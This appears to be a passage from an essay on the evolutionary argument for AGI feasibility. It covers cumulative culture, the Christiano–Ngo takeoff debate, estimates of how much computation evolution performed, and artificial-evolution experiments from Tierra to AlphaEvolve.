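Michelle Kline and Boyd found a clearer pattern in 2010 among ten island societies in Oceania. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of fishing tool, while Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. Ten societies are too few to rule out other explanations, and a count of tools is only a rough measure of what people know. *Complexity and technological evolution* similarly objects that two studies that researchers cite as evidence of growing complexity did not measure whether the technology became more complex. One counted outstanding scientific contributions over time, and the other traced how inventions such as the transistor grew out of earlier ones.

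In experiments, researchers can choose the size of the group. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 men play a computer game in which they could make a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net and learn from each other's attempts. Larger groups were better at keeping both techniques in use and at preserving the complicated one. In 2014 Muthukrishna and colleagues ran chains of ten generations in which each person learned an image-editing task from either one or five predecessors. In the last generation, the least skilled person with five teachers did better than the most skilled with one. But Nicolas Fay and colleagues reported in 2019 that larger groups made less progress in improving paper aeroplanes.

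*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review, concludes that culture is more likely to accumulate in larger groups and in groups whose members are only partly connected. People don't have to understand why techniques work, as long as they copy the successful ones.

Copying successful people is sometimes not enough to find the best solution. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 480 people fed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow and red nutrients. The best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, the cheapest kind. Participants worked in chains of four generations and passed advice to their successors. When all the plants were grey, scores rose by about 17 points per generation. When the plants were coloured, scores rose by only about 3 points, which could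 have been chance. Many participants matched the nutrients to the plants' colours, at about five times the cost of the best solution. They chose high-scoring teachers as often as the other participants did, but they tried fewer different solutions. A culture therefore also depends on individuals who explore and judge the results well, and reasoning power could help them do this.

### Brain and culture together

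The two explanations are compatible. If culture contains useful knowledge, individuals with larger brains can learn more of it, and the benefit can outweigh the extra energy their brains use. These individuals then add to the culture, which makes even larger brains worthwhile. Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues call this the cultural brain hypothesis.

Modest evidence from apes suggests that opportunities to learn from others also favour individual intelligence. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orang-utans with Bornean ones, which are more solitary in the wild. In zoos, where conditions were similar, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The two species differ in other ways too, so their social lives may not be the cause.

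The table separates the two influences as far as history allows.

| | Little accumulated culture | Rich accumulated culture |
|---|---|---|
| Ape brain | Wild chimpanzees, with a few local tool traditions | Apes raised by people, which learn many signs but no full language |
| Human brain | Early *Homo sapiens*, with fire and stone tools but no farming or writing | People today |

Apes gain little from human culture, and humans without much accumulated culture produce no science. Because the human brain and culture each make the other much more valuable, we can't assign a fixed percentage of humans' advantage over apes to culture.

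Deaf children in Nicaragua show how much a human brain can contribute when it inherits little language. Before the late 1970s, most of them grew up apart, using simple gestures they had developed with their families. After new schools brought them together, they created a sign language, and younger children who joined them made its grammar richer within a few years. They could do this without inheriting a finished language, but they needed contact with each other.

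*The origins of human cumulative culture* suggests that the decisive change may have been in how our ancestors lived. Couples formed lasting bonds, families moved often, and ties between in-laws linked many groups into networks through which knowledge could spread. If so, part of humans' power came from these networks rather than from better brains or better copying, and engineers could give AI systems the same advantage simply by connecting them.

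### Christiano's argument about what evolution selected for

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that evolution was not selecting for what makes humans powerful. Chimpanzees don't succeed by inventing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so selection put little pressure on those abilities. Simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities may therefore have been available for a long time. Selection also can't favour a trait because it will help distant descendants. And although shared knowledge is very valuable to a group, selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing their knowledge on.

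Christiano was discussing how suddenly AI might become powerful, and he expects fairly smooth progress because developers will be selecting for usefulness all along. His argument also matters for the difficulty of AGI. Animals had brains for more than 500 million years before one species built a civilization. That delay would suggest that the problem is very hard if selection had been pushing towards civilization the whole time, but it is much weaker evidence if selection was mostly pushing towards other things.

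Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced cultural skills, and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

- Such skills are not very useful until reasoning and social abilities are close to human level (40%).
- They would be useful, but evolution did not directly select for them (45%).
- They are too complex for a species with lesser abilities to acquire (15%).

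Only the second explanation fits Christiano's argument well. Ngo doubts that the obstacles to selection were that large, because other forms of cooperation have evolved among relatives and then spread more widely. If he is right and the first explanation is the main one, brainpower had to come first, and engineers may need to build a strong general reasoner before cultural learning brings large gains.

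Some evidence suggests that selection can quickly improve an animal's social skills. In a Russian breeding experiment that began in 1959, researchers selected foxes only for tameness. Brian Hare and colleagues reported in 2005 that the tame foxes' pups followed human pointing as well as dog puppies did, and better than fox pups from an unselected line. This supports Christiano's suggestion that simple improvements may be available for abilities that selection has neglected. But following a pointing finger is far simpler than building on another animal's inventions.

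Ngo's other reply is that engineers may overlook simple improvements too. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, and he doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted its value to chimpanzees. Developers also leave most of the details to automated training, so they may fail to specify the abilities they want. He put the chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement at only 30%.

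In the comments, Rohin Shah answers that what is selected for matters more than how skillfully it is selected. A student who learns physics for years may then pick up abstract algebra very quickly. He had not been trying to learn algebra before, so his sudden progress does not mean that he had been studying it badly. Shah argues that even clumsy developers would keep rewarding useful systems.

Yudkowsky's objection is harder to answer. A change in what selection favoured might explain when humans became powerful, but not why a few changes to an ape brain gave people so many abilities that nothing had selected for. Cumulative culture explains part of this, since people acquired the abilities over thousands of years. It doesn't explain why the same brain can learn both stone-working and nuclear physics. Christiano's argument therefore makes evolution's long delay weaker evidence that the human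 kind of generality is very hard to produce, but it doesn't show that producing it is easy.

### How culture changes the evolutionary argument

If culture accounts for most of the gain in human abilities since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, the last biological step was small, and engineers have less to reproduce. Training on human text already lets them skip the origin of language, and the text also contains much of the knowledge that culture has accumulated. They can add pictures and recordings to the training data. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that humanity's sudden rise had causes specific to evolution. One difference is that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, while developers can keep what a system has learned and build on it.

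Machines also avoid some of the limits on human culture. According to *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, the growing effort of learning what earlier generations knew restricts how much people can add. Software has to learn something only once, because engineers can copy the result. In the chain of experts and pupils, f is then practically 1, and the skill need never be lost.

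On the same view, an AGI has to match people who have learned from thousands of years of culture, which is a larger target than an evolved brain, and it has to do so in domains that include modern science and engineering. *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* gives the example of a space station, which no single specialist could recreate. Evolution on Earth shows that a biological process can produce brains able to take part in such a culture, but not that biological evolution alone can produce the abilities of a modern engineer.

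This creates a gap in the argument from evolutionary algorithms. A perfect rerun of biological evolution would at best produce creatures like early *Homo sapiens*, who would still have to discover agriculture, mathematics and physics. Simulating the thinking behind those discoveries would add little computation. Suppose that 50 billion people have lived for 30 years on average, and that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s. All their thinking would take about 5 × 10^34 FLOP, less than a millionth of Ajeya Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for all nervous systems since the first neurons. But people also learned by testing their ideas on real plants, metals and diseases. A simulation detailed enough for its inhabitants to discover chemistry might take far more computation than simulating their brains.

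Engineers could avoid this by teaching the evolved creatures what people already know. But the creatures would have to be able to learn from human culture despite having evolved in a different world, without our language or experience. The method would also no longer be a pure rerun of evolution.

Training on human knowledge has limits. The written record contains popular mistakes, as the experiment with coloured plants suggests, and it leaves out much that people learn by practice. Learning from it can also narrow the search for better solutions. *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* notes that in many studies, people who knew an existing solution explored less and missed more efficient ones. A system that only reproduces the record could match people on problems they have already solved, but to match them at research, it would also have to explore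 and recognize when a new idea is better. If Yudkowsky is right about what evolution added to the ape brain, the record cannot supply those abilities.

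## How much computation evolution performed

The argument from evolutionary algorithms works only if computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the natural selection that produced human brains (premise 3B). Natural selection didn't perform arithmetic operations that can be counted, so researchers estimate how much computation a computer would need to reproduce part of the process, usually the activity of every nervous system that has existed.

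Shulman and Bostrom justify counting nervous systems by noting that an evolutionary algorithm usually takes far more computation to score variants than to produce them. To score a candidate brain, a program would plausibly have to let it develop, learn and act. The number of neurons therefore matters more than the number of animals.

### From insects to 10^25 neurons

About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. A honeybee's brain has almost a million neurons, an ant's about 250,000 and a fruit fly's about 100,000, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which they considered a high estimate, and got 10^24 neurons. They multiplied this by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals and the tiny crustaceans called copepods, for a total of 10^25. Humans hardly affect this total, because the fewer than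 10 million people alive before agriculture had less than a ten-millionth of these neurons.

The amount of computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. The table multiplies each amount by 10^25 neurons and by a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds. The last column gives the speed a computer would need to finish the simulation in one year.

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | Total FLOP | FLOP/s to finish in a year |
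|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, with realistic electrical signals | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^47 | 10^40 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a one-year run of the simulation would require 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be near 10^34, a thousand times higher. At 10^31 FLOP/s, each neuron would get one operation per 1,000 seconds of simulated time, while even their least demanding model requires about one per second.

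This correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of Moore's law would not be enough. They assumed that computers become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, which is a factor of about 10^15 per century. Starting from the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s, computers would reach about 10^31 FLOP/s in a century, 10^34 in about 120 years, and 10^44 in nearly 190.

### Cotra's 10^41

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, reproduces her derivation:

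10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra dated the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, when animals separated from other complex life. That is nearly 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16. She based the number of animals on estimates that between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes (tiny worms) are alive today, and she assumed that each performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. Together they would perform about 10^25 FLOP/s.

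Cotra's figures imply that humans now perform almost as much computation as nematodes, since 7 billion brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s in total. But the human population was far smaller for almost all of human history, while the population of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. Cotra therefore treated the average animal as a nematode.

Cotra's total is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, but this is partly a coincidence. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has 302 neurons. If that is typical, the worms in her estimate have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, roughly a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's count, and she allowed each neuron about 33 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^25 neurons would perform 10^43 FLOP in a billion years. At the rate implied by her figure for the human brain, about 12,000 FLOP/s per neuron, they would perform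 about 4 × 10^45 FLOP.

The figure for the human brain is very uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023). We also know very little about how many worms lived 400 million years ago. Cotra's 10^41 is a reasonable central guess, but it could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

To guess from this estimate how much computation AGI would require, one must also assume that engineers' designs and training methods are about as efficient as natural selection. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, describes this as treating evolution as a very large search through possible brains and environments. If engineers can search more efficiently, they will need less than 10^41 FLOP, so many people treat the figure as a loose upper limit.

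### Does the environment have to be simulated too?

Sempere objects that Cotra counted only neurons. Simulating what a neuron does requires the signals that reach it, and many of those depend on the animal's surroundings, so the surroundings must be simulated too. The Go program AlphaGo similarly needed a simulated board as well as a neural network.

He suggests two standards for how much computation it takes to simulate a world. One is a computer that meets the recommended requirements for Minecraft, a video game set in a landscape of blocks, and can perform about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The other is a supercomputer that was built to simulate the atmosphere and can perform 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

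One such world would add almost nothing to the total. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running the Minecraft hardware throughout the period would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and an older atmospheric simulation would take 4 × 10^29. The supercomputer in Sempere's example would perform 6 × 10^32 FLOP in 10^16 seconds, which is still less than a hundred-millionth of Cotra's estimate.

But a weather model contains no food or predators, and an ordinary computer running Minecraft can't keep track of 10^21 animals. The computation required depends mainly on how detailed each animal's surroundings need to be. A reader worked through this in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Using an extra 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s to simulate the environment would raise Cotra's total by only 40%. Spread over Earth's surface, this would give each ten-metre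 square about 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly as much as a high-end graphics card, but each nematode would get only about 4,000 FLOP/s. Giving every nematode 10^11 FLOP/s, as much as a modest graphics card, would raise the total to about 10^48 FLOP.

The reader doubted that worms need such detailed surroundings and preferred one card for each human-sized animal. With ten billion such animals, the same budget would give each 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photographic images. Sempere replied that animals and objects would cross between squares, and that it could be hard to keep the world consistent if the computer simulated only occupied areas in detail.

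In a passage quoted in the discussion, Cotra assumed that running an AI system takes much more computation than running its environment. This is clearly true for a system that learns from text or images, which take almost no computation to supply. For systems that play video games, she thought the two amounts were roughly similar. She was less sure about training in a complex simulated world, though she still expected the AI system to account for most of the computation. Another commenter noted that recorded data can't entirely replace such a world, because recordings don't respond to what the system does.

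Shulman and Bostrom argue that the best environment for evolving intelligence probably would not closely resemble nature. In nature, animals had to digest food and escape predators. An engineer could instead reward abstract reasoning in a simple artificial world, and might be able to test an animal's abilities without simulating its whole life.

No one knows how simple such a world could be. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to find the least detailed environment that might produce intelligence, and gave up. They could not find a principled way to decide how fine the detail should be, how much of Earth to include or which periods to leave out. They also noticed that simplifying the environment defeats the purpose of the estimate, which was to rely on what actually happened. The only evolutionary search known to have produced human-level intelligence took place across a whole planet,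 so every simplification that reduces the computation needed for a rerun also makes the rerun less certain to succeed.

### Counting atoms

A blog post, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, argues that neurons should have no special status in the calculation. When a person learns, activity in the brain directly improves the brain. Evolution improves DNA, and an animal's thoughts affect that process only by changing how many offspring it leaves. Its heart and stomach affect it in the same way, as does the weather. The post therefore proposes simulating everything at the level of molecules, and allows one FLOP per second for each atom:

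10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The post gives a total of 10^70 FLOP, but Ahuja and Schmidt point out that its own inputs multiply to 10^60. They add that one FLOP per second per atom is far too little, because each atom interacts with others. Ordinary molecular simulations update every atom about 10^15 times per simulated second, which would raise the total to at least 10^75. The allowance for other life and the environment is also arbitrary, since a million times humanity's mass is less than the mass of the atmosphere.

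An atom-by-atom simulation of Earth's history would take too much computation to be feasible, but that amount isn't a useful estimate of what evolving intelligence requires. Selection acts on what an animal's body and brain do, and most atomic movements don't affect that. Neurons have no special status in evolution, but an engineer who wants to evolve minds can choose what to simulate.

### How much computation could sunlight have powered?

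Energy offers another way to limit the estimates. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a calculation by the forecaster Ege Erdil, who started with the roughly 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight that Earth absorbs each year. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least

energy per bit = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space, a year's sunlight could pay for about 10^47 erasures. Erdil then reduced this figure for four reasons:

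- Earth's surface is at about 300 K, which removes two orders of magnitude.
- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three.
- Real systems use much more energy than the theoretical minimum, which removes four or five.
- Most sunlight never contributed to evolution, which removes two or three.

He settled on 10^36 FLOP per year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The reductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, so the billion-year estimate could be anywhere from 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP. The last two reductions are guesses about waste, and without them the limit would be between 10^51 and 10^52.

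Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower the limit by using the efficiency of a human body or brain instead of the theoretical minimum. They reason that the average joule of sunlight surely produced less computation than a joule used by a person. This gives upper limits of 2 × 10^40 FLOP from the body's efficiency and 6 × 10^40 FLOP from the brain's, both slightly below Cotra's estimate.

These limits are much less reliable than they look. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight could power 2 × 10^47 FLOP, over a million times either limit. The calculation behind the limits must therefore include further large reductions, and the limits are only as reliable as those reductions.

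The food supply provides a simpler check on Cotra's estimate. Photosynthesis captures roughly 10^14 watts, and a human body uses about 100 watts while its brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. If animals ate everything that photosynthesis produced and were as efficient as people, they could perform about 10^27 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^43 FLOP over a billion years. That rate is a hundred times Cotra's figure, so her estimate is compatible with the available food.

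These energy limits don't apply to how much computation it would take to rerun evolution on a computer. As Ahuja and Schmidt note, simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself. Shulman and Bostrom's upper figure of 3 × 10^51 FLOP can therefore be correct for simulating neurons in great detail, even though real animals could never have performed that much computation.

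| Figure | Total FLOP | What it represents | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10^41 | Estimate of the computation done by animals | Nematodes are typical, and their numbers stayed about the same |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | Estimated cost of simulating neurons | 10^25 neurons for a billion years, in a cheap environment |
| A graphics card for every worm | 10^48 | Example of an expensive environment | Even the smallest animals need detailed surroundings |
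| Atom-by-atom simulation | 10^60 | Illustration of extreme detail | One FLOP per second is enough for each atom |
| Erdil | 10^45 | Rough limit from sunlight | His guesses about wasted energy |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 | Proposed upper limit from sunlight | Human efficiency, with further large reductions |

### Paying for evolution's failures

All these figures cover a single run of evolution on one planet, which is enough only if the non-hard premise is true. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil put the correction for luck at no more than six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to at most 10^47.

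That seems too small, because Erdil used Hanson's model, in which an expanding civilization arises only once per 10^20 planets. Simulating 10^20 planets would add 20 orders of magnitude. But Erdil also used a point from the AI researcher John Schulman (not Carl Shulman), that many separate runs are much less useful than one long run with the same total computation.

The hard-steps model explains the difference. With six hard steps, the chance of success depends on the sixth power of the time available, so running one simulation about 2,200 times as long makes success 10^20 times as likely. With three steps, the simulation would have to run about 5 million times as long. Engineers can take advantage of this because they can keep a simulated planet habitable for as long as they like. But extra time doesn't help with single-trial steps. The figure of one in 10^20 also includes obstacles that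 engineers can bypass.

Erdil gives another argument that no correction is needed. If every ability relevant to general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, and the last hard step came about 300 million years ago, evolving those abilities took no unusual luck. But the dates can't rule out that human intelligence was itself the last hard step.

### Comparison with AI training

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run of xAI's 2025 language model Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's estimate of evolution's computation is 2 × 10^14 times as large. On her figures, the world's animals perform as much computation every 50 seconds as the whole Grok 4 training run.

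Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. At the same efficiency, performing 10^41 FLOP would use more energy than Earth absorbs from sunlight in 50,000 years and cost about 10^23 dollars, nearly a billion times the world's annual economic output.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that developers often keep the size of their training runs secret, so there may have been larger ones, but they can't have been large enough to change the comparison. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's list has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates at about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. Running at full speed for a year, the centre would perform about 4 × 10^28 operations.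 A hundred such centres running for ten years would still fall short of 10^41 operations by more than nine orders of magnitude.

Google's PaLM model of 2022 used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in training, about 17 orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate. The gap has narrowed quickly because the computation used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold every 17 months. The dates that forecasters derive from her estimate depend partly on how long this growth can continue.

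Ahuja and Schmidt find the estimate hard to take seriously because AI systems have achieved so much with so little computation. By Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4 took only about as much computation as Cotra's figure implies animals performed in two seconds. Cotra's figure could still be right about animals, because GPT-4's developers had calculated adjustments and human writing, which a program that relied on mutation and selection alone would lack. For premise 3B to hold, engineers would have to make such a program use many orders of magnitude less computation than simulating every neuron would. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the possible reduction is 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

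## What artificial evolution has and has not produced

No computer can repeat the evolution of every nervous system, but researchers have run much smaller evolutionary searches for decades. Many of these belong to artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software and other artificial systems. Russell Standish notes in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that the observation selection effect applies to Earth's biosphere but not to artificial life. The researcher exists whether or not a simulated population ever gets beyond copying itself. This gives artificial life one advantage over Earth's history as evidence about blind search, because researchers can count failures as well as successes.

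### How digital evolution works

Artificial evolution, like natural evolution, works by variation, copying and selection. In most evolutionary algorithms, the experimenter writes a formula that scores each candidate for selection. In other systems, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time, so nobody specifies what counts as success. The biologist Tom Ray preferred this kind of competition because he thought programs would discover ways of exploiting each other that no designer would think of.

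Most of this research aims at open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes this as the continuing production of new, adaptive structures with no built-in limit on diversity or complexity. Researchers don't fully agree on the definition. Tim Taylor distinguishes three kinds of open-endedness in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018), and *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) says no single simple test covers every kind.

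*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) gives a formal version. If C(i) is the complexity of the system at stage i, then

for every stage i there is a later stage j with C(j) > C(i)

A stronger version also requires that complexity never fall by much. No finite experiment can confirm that a system meets either version, because its complexity might level off after the experiment ends. The definition also allows complexity to grow so slowly that nothing interesting appears in a billion years, so even an open-ended system might never produce intelligence.

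In practice, researchers measure what happens during a run. In 1996 Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed measuring evolutionary activity, which depends on how long each new component of a population stays in use. A later set of measures, MODES, tracks change, novelty, complexity and ecological variety, but some of these measures make sense only in one system. According to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), the complexity of most artificial systems levels off.

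### Parasites in Tierra

In the early 1990s Ray started his system, Tierra, with a single program of 80 instructions in a block of memory that could hold about 60,000 instructions. The program could only copy itself. Once the memory was 80% full, Tierra began to remove programs, mainly those that were old or made many errors.

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that parasites typically appeared among his self-copying programs within a few million executed instructions. In one case, a single changed bit made a program misjudge its own length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the code for copying. The offspring could still reproduce by running a neighbour's copying code. Resistant programs of 79 instructions evolved, followed by parasites of 51 instructions that got around the resistance. Hyper-parasites took over the parasites' processor time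 and drove them to extinction. Some of the later programs could reproduce only next to others like themselves, and cheats of 27 instructions exploited them. Ray had designed none of these relationships. In a longer run, a program evolved a more efficient copying loop, using a technique programmers call "unrolling the loop".

Long runs were less eventful. When selection did not favour any particular size, programs stayed around 80 instructions long for the first 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions executed. Their length then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another one or two million, and stayed in that range until the runs ended, after as many as 2.86 billion. When Ray favoured large programs, growth usually stopped in the upper hundreds, though in one run programs exceeded 23,000 instructions. The longer programs were not necessarily more capable, and the adaptations Ray describes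 are all ways of getting copied more effectively, sometimes by exploiting other programs.

### How Avida's programs learned logic

In Avida, a later system of the same kind, programs can also earn extra processor time by performing logic functions on 32-bit strings. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs have only one built-in logic operation, NAND, and must use it at least five times to perform EQU.

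*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes populations of 3,600 programs that could at first only copy themselves. A program's processor time doubled if it performed one of the simplest functions, and was multiplied by 4, 8 or 16 for harder ones and by 32 for EQU. The populations evolved for roughly 16,000 generations, and the experimenters varied which functions earned extra processor time.

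| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations that could earn a reward only for EQU never evolved it, even though they tested more genotypes than the other populations, about 21 million each compared with 12 million. Lenski and colleagues calculate that 16 mutations to the original program could in principle have produced EQU. With 26 possible instructions at each position, a particular set of 16 would turn up by chance in about one genome in 4 × 10^22. Many other sets would also work, so the true odds were better, but the search still needed useful intermediate stages.

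Fitness did not rise steadily in the successful populations. In the one that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, 45 of the 111 steps leading to EQU raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The last step before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU. Three of the 23 successful programs depended on a harmful mutation immediately before EQU appeared, so blind search can sometimes get past a brief drop in fitness.

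Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful simpler stages, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good reply to doubts that selection can build complex features. But the evolutionary argument depends on whether similar stages lead to human intelligence, and in this experiment the researchers supplied the stages by choosing which functions to reward. The results illustrate on a small scale the difference between Non-hard Intelligence and Hard Intelligence, but they don't show which is true of brains.

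Avida is also limited because it rewards only nine functions. Late in the traced run, the programs were performing all nine, so they could gain no further rewards.

### Virtual bodies and obstacle courses

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and nervous systems of simulated creatures together. The bodies were made of jointed blocks, and each genome described both the blocks and the circuits that moved them. A genome could reuse the description of a limb, so one mutation could change all four of a creature's flippers at once. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* shows the results of many separate runs that selected for swimming, walking, jumping, following a target or winning control of a green cube. Some of the movements would have been hard to design by hand. Others relied on mistakes in the simulated physics that gave creatures free energy, which evolution readily exploits.

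Sims used a parallel supercomputer, the Connection Machine CM-5, but *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes how other researchers later repeated his work on ordinary PCs. Even with cheaper computing, creatures evolved nearly twenty years after the original work showed no clear advance in behaviour over Sims's light-followers. Each run rewarded a fixed task, and populations tended to settle on whichever body earned the reward most easily.

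Wang, Lehman and Clune (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tried to avoid this by letting the tasks evolve as well. POET pairs a two-legged walker with an obstacle course. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) describes three steps that it repeats:

- It makes new courses by mutating those whose walkers already do well enough.
- It trains each walker on its own course.
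- It tries every walker on every course, and replaces the current walker wherever another does better.

Exchanging walkers between courses helps because a gait learned on one course can get a walker past an obstacle on another. POET solved many courses that Wang and colleagues could not solve by training a walker on them directly or by making one course gradually harder.

But POET described every course with a few numbers, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps, and it eventually exhausted the variety these allowed. *Enhanced POET* (2020) attributed POET's limitations to its restricted setting and the lack of a general measure of progress. It introduced such a measure, a count of new challenges created and solved. The count leveled off with the original description of the courses but was still rising with a richer one when the experiment ended, although the walkers had learned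 only to walk.

### Replicators from random programs

Tierra and Avida both begin with a self-copying program that a person wrote. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began instead with 131,072 short programs made of random bytes, in a language with ten instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and cut it in half again. This let programs overwrite themselves and each other, and nothing scored them. Within 16,000 rounds, self-copying programs took over in 40% of the runs.

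Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because the programs rewrote each other, since replicators appeared about as often without random mutations. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same Google team, reversed much of that conclusion in *BFF*. The original experiments could detect replicators only after they had spread. The 2026 team used a test that recognizes a single replicator, and counted how many programs they had to examine before finding one.

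| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs rewriting each other | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful value added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Random sampling with well-chosen bytes found replicators about fifty times faster than the interacting programs did, but interaction was still necessary for a replicator to spread. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza had also found self-replicating programs by random search.

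These experiments are closer to the origin of life, which the non-hard premise takes for granted, than to the origin of intelligence. They are more useful as evidence of how much the appearance of replicators depends on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes, and none appeared by itself. They shortened it to 25 bytes in a modified version of the language, but no replicator appeared by itself there either, after billions of executions.

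The changes after replication began were modest. On a simulated Z80, a processor from the 1970s, several generations of replicators displaced each other, and the later ones used more efficient copying instructions. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity such systems can reach.

### Evolution guided by language models

The most impressive recent results come from systems in which a language model proposes the changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, keeps a population of programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model rewrites some of the better programs and an automatic evaluator scores the new versions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical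 problems and reported that it matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea to coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software. Each agent edits its own code, and an archive keeps many of the resulting agents, including mediocre ones, as starting points for further changes. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that scores rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14% to 31% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The underlying language model stayed the same while the tools and procedures around it evolved.

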